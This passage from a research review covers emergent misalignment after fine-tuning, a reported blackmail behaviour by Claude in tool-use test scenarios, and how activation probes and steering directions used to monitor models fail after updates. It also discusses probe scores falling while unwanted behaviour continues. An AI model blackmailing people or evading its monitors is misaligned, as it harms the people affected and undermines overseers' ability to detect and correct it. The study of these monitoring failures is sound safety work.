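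Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure occurred because Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of chat, so in unfamiliar scenarios with tools the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In line with this, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also report that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

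The improvements lasted through a further stage of reinforcement learning, which is encouraging, but this stage used environments chosen to teach harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. The result doesn't show that the disposition would survive training that rewarded something else, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

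Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gives a more sober assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best on one family of failures, and their own first attempt also generalised poorly.

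### Which kind of stability would be enough?

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of preventing emergent misalignment while a model learns from harmful data. The table averages their results over insecure code and the three kinds of harmful advice. The third column shows whether the model still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, which indicates how much each method interferes with learning. The last column comes from a separate, harmless task in which symbols such as + and × swap meanings.

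| Protection during training | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained subject | Correct on swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| KL penalty on outputs for the new data | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Penalty on all movement of hidden activity | 18.8% | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| Steering with the "evil" persona vector | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| 5% extra safe examples, specially selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% |

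Each result comes from a single run. The penalty on hidden activity had no effect on anything, including learning, so it was probably too weak to hold the activity in place. The result therefore leaves open whether representational stability can protect a disposition.

They did not test a limit on weight change, but it probably wouldn't be enough. Freezing every weight preserves all existing behaviour but prevents learning. Any looser limit lets the weights change, and a rank-one change can be enough to cause broad misalignment. If Soligo and colleagues are right that broad misalignment takes a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment, a penalty on distance from the original weights would favour the broad kind. The path of the weights during training isn't a reliable warning either. Rao and colleagues saw a sharp turn in their adapter's path during the first phase of training but none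 in the later phases, although the model's behaviour changed again. Penalising each weight change according to its effect on the output would help, but only for the prompts used to estimate that effect.

Matching the old outputs comes closer to protecting what a developer cares about. In the table, a penalty computed only on the new prompts greatly reduced harmful answers to unrelated questions. It also prevented the model from learning swapped arithmetic, which requires answers that the original model would almost never give, but it did no harm on questions in Faroese, a more realistic task. Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread, so the protection may not last.

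An output penalty can also barely penalise changes in rare behaviour, even on the prompts it covers. Suppose the probability of a harmful answer rises a thousandfold, from 0.001% to 1%, while the other answers keep their relative proportions. The KL divergence from the old distribution to the new one is only about 0.01, compared with 0.35 for the harmless fall in confidence from 90% to 51%. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary changes in wording may therefore also allow a large increase in how often the model gives harmful answers.

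The greater danger comes from prompts that nobody included in the set. A developer who knew that Python formatting brought out malicious answers could add prompts with that formatting, but the cues aren't always easy to guess. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the training data came with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring out the unwanted persona.

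Holding trait-related activity steady is appealing because one direction may affect behaviour in situations that no test covers. The steering method in the table does this indirectly. It adds the "evil" vector to the model's activity during training, so the model can fit harmful data without moving its own weights in that direction, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. This method prevented misalignment better than the others and did little harm to performance on the harmless fine-tuning tasks. It failed badly in reinforcement learning. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 66% to 91% without the vector, but fell to 38% when the researchers added it at the strength used in the table.

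Even steady activity along a trait direction doesn't guarantee steady behaviour. Later layers could change how they respond to that activity, just as the two-weight network changed its output when only its second weight moved. The activity might also be steady on the prompts a developer measures but rise on others. In OLMo 3, the persona directions persisted through post-training while the strength of the traits changed, so a developer has to track the amount of activity along a direction as well as whether the direction persists.

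Traits that nobody thought to measure can still go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues tried to address this by ranking features by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, without using a test for misbehaviour. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features ranked in the top 100. But the researchers already knew what they were looking for. The next step is to find which features cause misbehaviour, and they say they don't know how well that would work without a test that elicits the misbehaviour.

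## Probes and stored representations in a model that changes

A developer who monitors a trait along a fixed direction needs that direction to keep its meaning as the model changes. The model's later layers can adapt when activity shifts, because training changes them too, but anything outside the model that reads or edits its activity stays as it was. Examples are a monitoring probe that a company fits once and leaves running, a steering direction that it adds to the activity to change behaviour, and a database of stored embeddings (vectors that represent documents or images) that people search with a newer encoder. All of these can fail while the model behaves exactly as before. Similarly, decoders fitted to an animal's neurons on one day can fail weeks later, although the brain's own readouts may keep adjusting.

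### How often frozen probes fail

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested four kinds of linear probe on two open models, Gemma 2 (two billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (seven billion). The probes read the model's activations at the end of a prompt. The first three kinds detected harmful prompts, personal information, and high-stakes situations. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal probes, distinguished dangerous requests from safe ones that only sound dangerous.

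Duan froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Three were LoRA adapters, trained on general instructions, safety or removing personal information, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a safety adapter trained on an already quantised model, a method called QLoRA. Some kinds of quantisation were available only for Qwen, so the other models received fewer updates. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 cases.

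The score was AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive prompt above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a probe below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
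| Quantisation of weights and activity | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to reproduce the original model's outputs, and here it also left the activity nearly unchanged. The difference between the two methods is large, but the exact percentages for fine-tuning are less certain than a sample of 1,680 cases would normally make them, because all the cases come from eight trained adapters. The higher figure for QLoRA is also hard to interpret, because its adapters were trained only on safety data, whereas the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data.

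Probes for personal information failed most often, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for refusal. These rates include the quantised models, where large drops were rare. In the fine-tuned models alone, at least 82% of the personal-information cases had a large drop. Duan suggests that these probes rely on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning can easily displace, and some of the adapters were trained on this kind of text. The refusal probes' labels describe the prompt and not the model's response, so their stability doesn't show that refusal itself was stable.

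A probe can become much less useful as a monitor even when its AUC falls only slightly. The median high-stakes probe lost 0.014 in AUC, but with the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the share of high-stakes prompts it caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Duan used measurements of the original model to partly predict which probes would fail. If a developer could recheck only 30% of the probes, choosing them with this predictor would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in probe performance than simpler ways of choosing them. The predictor was not clearly better than a table of past averages on a model it hadn't been fitted to.

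### Mapping new activity back onto old

In most cases, the updated model still carried the information. Duan refitted probes in 42 cases, using labels and the updated model's activity, and they regained a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Refitting requires labelled examples for every property being monitored. Realignment needs none, provided that the old model is still available:

1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through both the old and the updated model.
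2. Record the two activity vectors, h and h′, that each prompt evokes at the probe's layer.
3. Fit a map from the new activity to the old, for example by choosing the matrix A and vector b that minimise Σᵢ‖A·h′ᵢ + b − hᵢ‖².
4. For each later prompt, apply the map to the new activity and pass the result to the frozen probe.
5. Test the combination on prompts that weren't used to fit the map.

In the two-unit example, a rotation moved (1, 0) to (0, 1) and made the frozen readout useless. The map rotates the activity back, so the readout works again. The same map works for every probe at that layer.

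Duan tested realignment in 216 cases. The probe needed no repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. But the two most fragile kinds of probe recovered almost completely. Personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes returned to slightly above their original 0.951. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

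Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes decayed much faster than in Duan's results. The models were small transformers trained from scratch on made-up stories. Probes for facts in the stories, such as a character's name, fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A map fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs restored them in all nine cases, which included probes moved between models with different random starting weights. The faster decay may be because Dingeto continued to train whole networks, while Duan added small adapters to finished models. Duan's failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how well probes would work after a long period of further training.

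Dingeto also restricted the map to see what kind of change it had to undo. A rotation alone recovered about half the loss. Nearly full recovery also required stretching or mixing the activity along 16 to 64 dimensions in a 256-unit layer. Since a rotation preserves relational geometry, this suggests the geometry had changed too.

If the probe is linear with weights w, its score on the mapped activity is

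w·(A·h′ + b) = (Aᵀw)·h′ + w·b

Using a matrix A to map the new model's activations to the old model's, then applying the old probe with weights w, is equivalent to applying a linear probe with weights Aᵀw directly to the new activations. When the map is fitted by least squares, training a new linear probe to reproduce the old probe's scores on the same unlabelled prompts would give the same weights. Realignment therefore copies the old probe's classifications, including the wrong ones.

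### What realignment can miss

Realignment can't restore information that the model no longer stores, and a map that fits well doesn't show that the information is still there. In the earlier example where training silenced a weakly active unit that carried the class, the best map still accounts for 99% of the old activity's squared length, but a probe for the class performs at chance. A developer should therefore test the realigned probe itself, on prompts that include the rare cases it is meant to catch.

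Dingeto produced a loss of this kind by training a model to make its activity resemble a reconstruction of that activity from a written description. Facts missing from the reconstruction disappeared from the model's activity, and even refitted probes couldn't recover them. The model still predicted text as well as before, so testing its outputs would not have revealed the loss.

To prevent such losses, Dingeto trains the model alongside simple linear predictors of chosen facts. In a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, this raised the AUC of newly fitted probes for 64 chosen words from just under 0.80 to about 0.98, while text prediction worsened little or not at all. But when training continued without the predictors, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps. Using them at every tenth step preserved considerably more of it.

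The information can also survive while its link to behaviour changes. After fine-tuning, a model might represent the danger in a request as clearly as before but comply with it. A realigned probe would still flag the request, so a developer could use it to detect dangerous requests but not to predict what the model will do. Dingeto found that a fact can be easy to decode even when replacing the activity that carries it barely affects behaviour.

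A suppressed behaviour can also return while the edit that suppressed it stays mostly in place. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in five models by editing their weights. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised the average refusal rate from 6% back to 61%, but left such edits almost intact. Refusal had evidently returned through a different mechanism, which a probe for the original refusal direction could miss. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore measures, at each checkpoint, both how far the refusal direction has moved and how much refusal still depends on it.

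*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that when a frozen probe's score is used as a training signal, the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. One remedy it tests is to keep refitting the probe on labelled examples as the model changes. Realignment only reproduces the old probe's scores, so it would be a poor substitute if training had changed how the behaviour arises.

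### Describing activity by its relation to anchors

Realignment has to be repeated after each update. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, instead describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of example inputs, called anchors:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

A probe trained on these angles can be applied to any model that has processed the same anchors, even if the models differ in width. The main version joins the activity of all layers into one vector before measuring the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models.

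Like CKA, these angles are unchanged by rotation but change under uneven stretching. For example, if an input evokes the activity vector (1, 1) and an anchor evokes (1, 0), the two vectors are 45 degrees apart. If the first unit's activity triples, they become (3, 1) and (3, 0), which are about 18 degrees apart. Relative representations therefore don't protect against the uneven stretching that Dingeto found.

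Bakker and Louizos moved probes between independently trained language models without using labels from the new model. Depending on the type of task, the probes kept 85% to 99% of their above-chance performance on average. Some transfers failed completely. Probes that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 52% on GPT-OSS-20B, where chance is 50%. Probes trained on that model reached 79%, so the information was present but arranged differently than in the transferred probes' original model.

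They also tested the method on updates to a single model. They trained probes on the prompts Duan had used for refusal, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of average AUC losses, in hundredths.

| Model | Standard probes, one layer | Anchored probes, one layer | Anchored probes, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 | 3.3 to 4.2 |
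| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8 to 8.1 | 6.5 to 13.0 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The six-layer probes were clearly the most stable, but it is hard to tell how much the anchors contributed. No standard probe read six layers at once, and with a single layer, anchoring made the losses worse in one of the two models. Invariance to rotation doesn't seem to explain the result. A shared rotation cancels only if the updated model processes the anchors again, and reprocessing them helped the six-layer probes little and sometimes increased their losses.

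The standard probes' losses are also a reason not to rely on Duan's ranking of fragile and stable probes. Duan's refusal probes rarely dropped much, but the standard probes for the same distinction lost about 5 to 10 points here after a different fine-tuning run.

Steering directions can also become outdated when a model changes. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three language models and found that it turned steadily during instruction fine-tuning, with the largest changes early on. An outdated direction may still be useful. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), steering vectors trained on fine-tuned models gave related base models 28% to 74% of the improvement that the base models' own vectors produced. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) uses shared anchors to rebuild a steering direction in a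 new model without labelled examples of the behaviour.

### Searching old embeddings with a new encoder

An image search system stores an embedding of every picture in its gallery and compares each query's embedding with the stored ones. If a new encoder's embeddings aren't comparable with the old ones, the operator has to re-encode the whole gallery, which can take hundreds of GPU hours according to *VIBRA* (2026). In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained new face-recognition encoders to work with an old gallery. The old encoder had learned from half the people in the training data, and the new ones from all of them.

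| Encoder for the queries | Gallery | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Old | old | 59.3% |
| New, trained independently | old | 0% |
| New, with a penalty on distance from old embeddings | old | 0.5% |
| New, trained to suit the old classifier | old | 67.2% to 70.7% |
| New, trained independently | encoded again | 76.9% |

The successful method adds a second term to the training loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ·L_old classifier(θ)

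The new encoder has to produce embeddings that the old classifier, which stays fixed, assigns to the right people. The embedding of a new photograph therefore tends to be close to the old embeddings of the same person. Embeddings can move as long as the old classifier still works, whereas the distance penalty discouraged any movement. Shen and colleagues suggest that the penalty failed because it was too restrictive. Compatibility did reduce performance, with the compatible encoders scoring about three points lower than the independent one when the gallery was encoded again.

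More recent work on text search often leaves the new encoder unchanged and fits an adapter that maps its queries into the old space, much like realignment. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five types of adapter on 15 pairs of encoders. An adapter beat keeping the old encoder on only one pair, and by just 0.004 in recall, the share of relevant documents that appear in the top ten results. In a typical upgrade, recall was 0.83 with the old encoder and 0.88 with the new one, but only 0.56 with the best adapter. Earlier work had reported adapters reaching 95% to 99% of the new encoder's recall, but in this example the old encoder already reached 94.7%.

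It worked much better to have the old index propose 50 candidates for each query and the new encoder encode and rank them. In the same upgrade, this method came within about 0.002 of the new encoder's recall after encoding 26% of the documents. An operator who wants to retire the old index still has to encode the remaining documents eventually.

Adapters probably did worse here than in Duan's experiments for two reasons. First, Duan mapped between versions of the same model, whereas most of these encoders were trained separately. The one successful pair came from the same family. Second, a probe can work if the mapping preserves just one distinction, while a search depends on small differences in distance among as many as a million documents.
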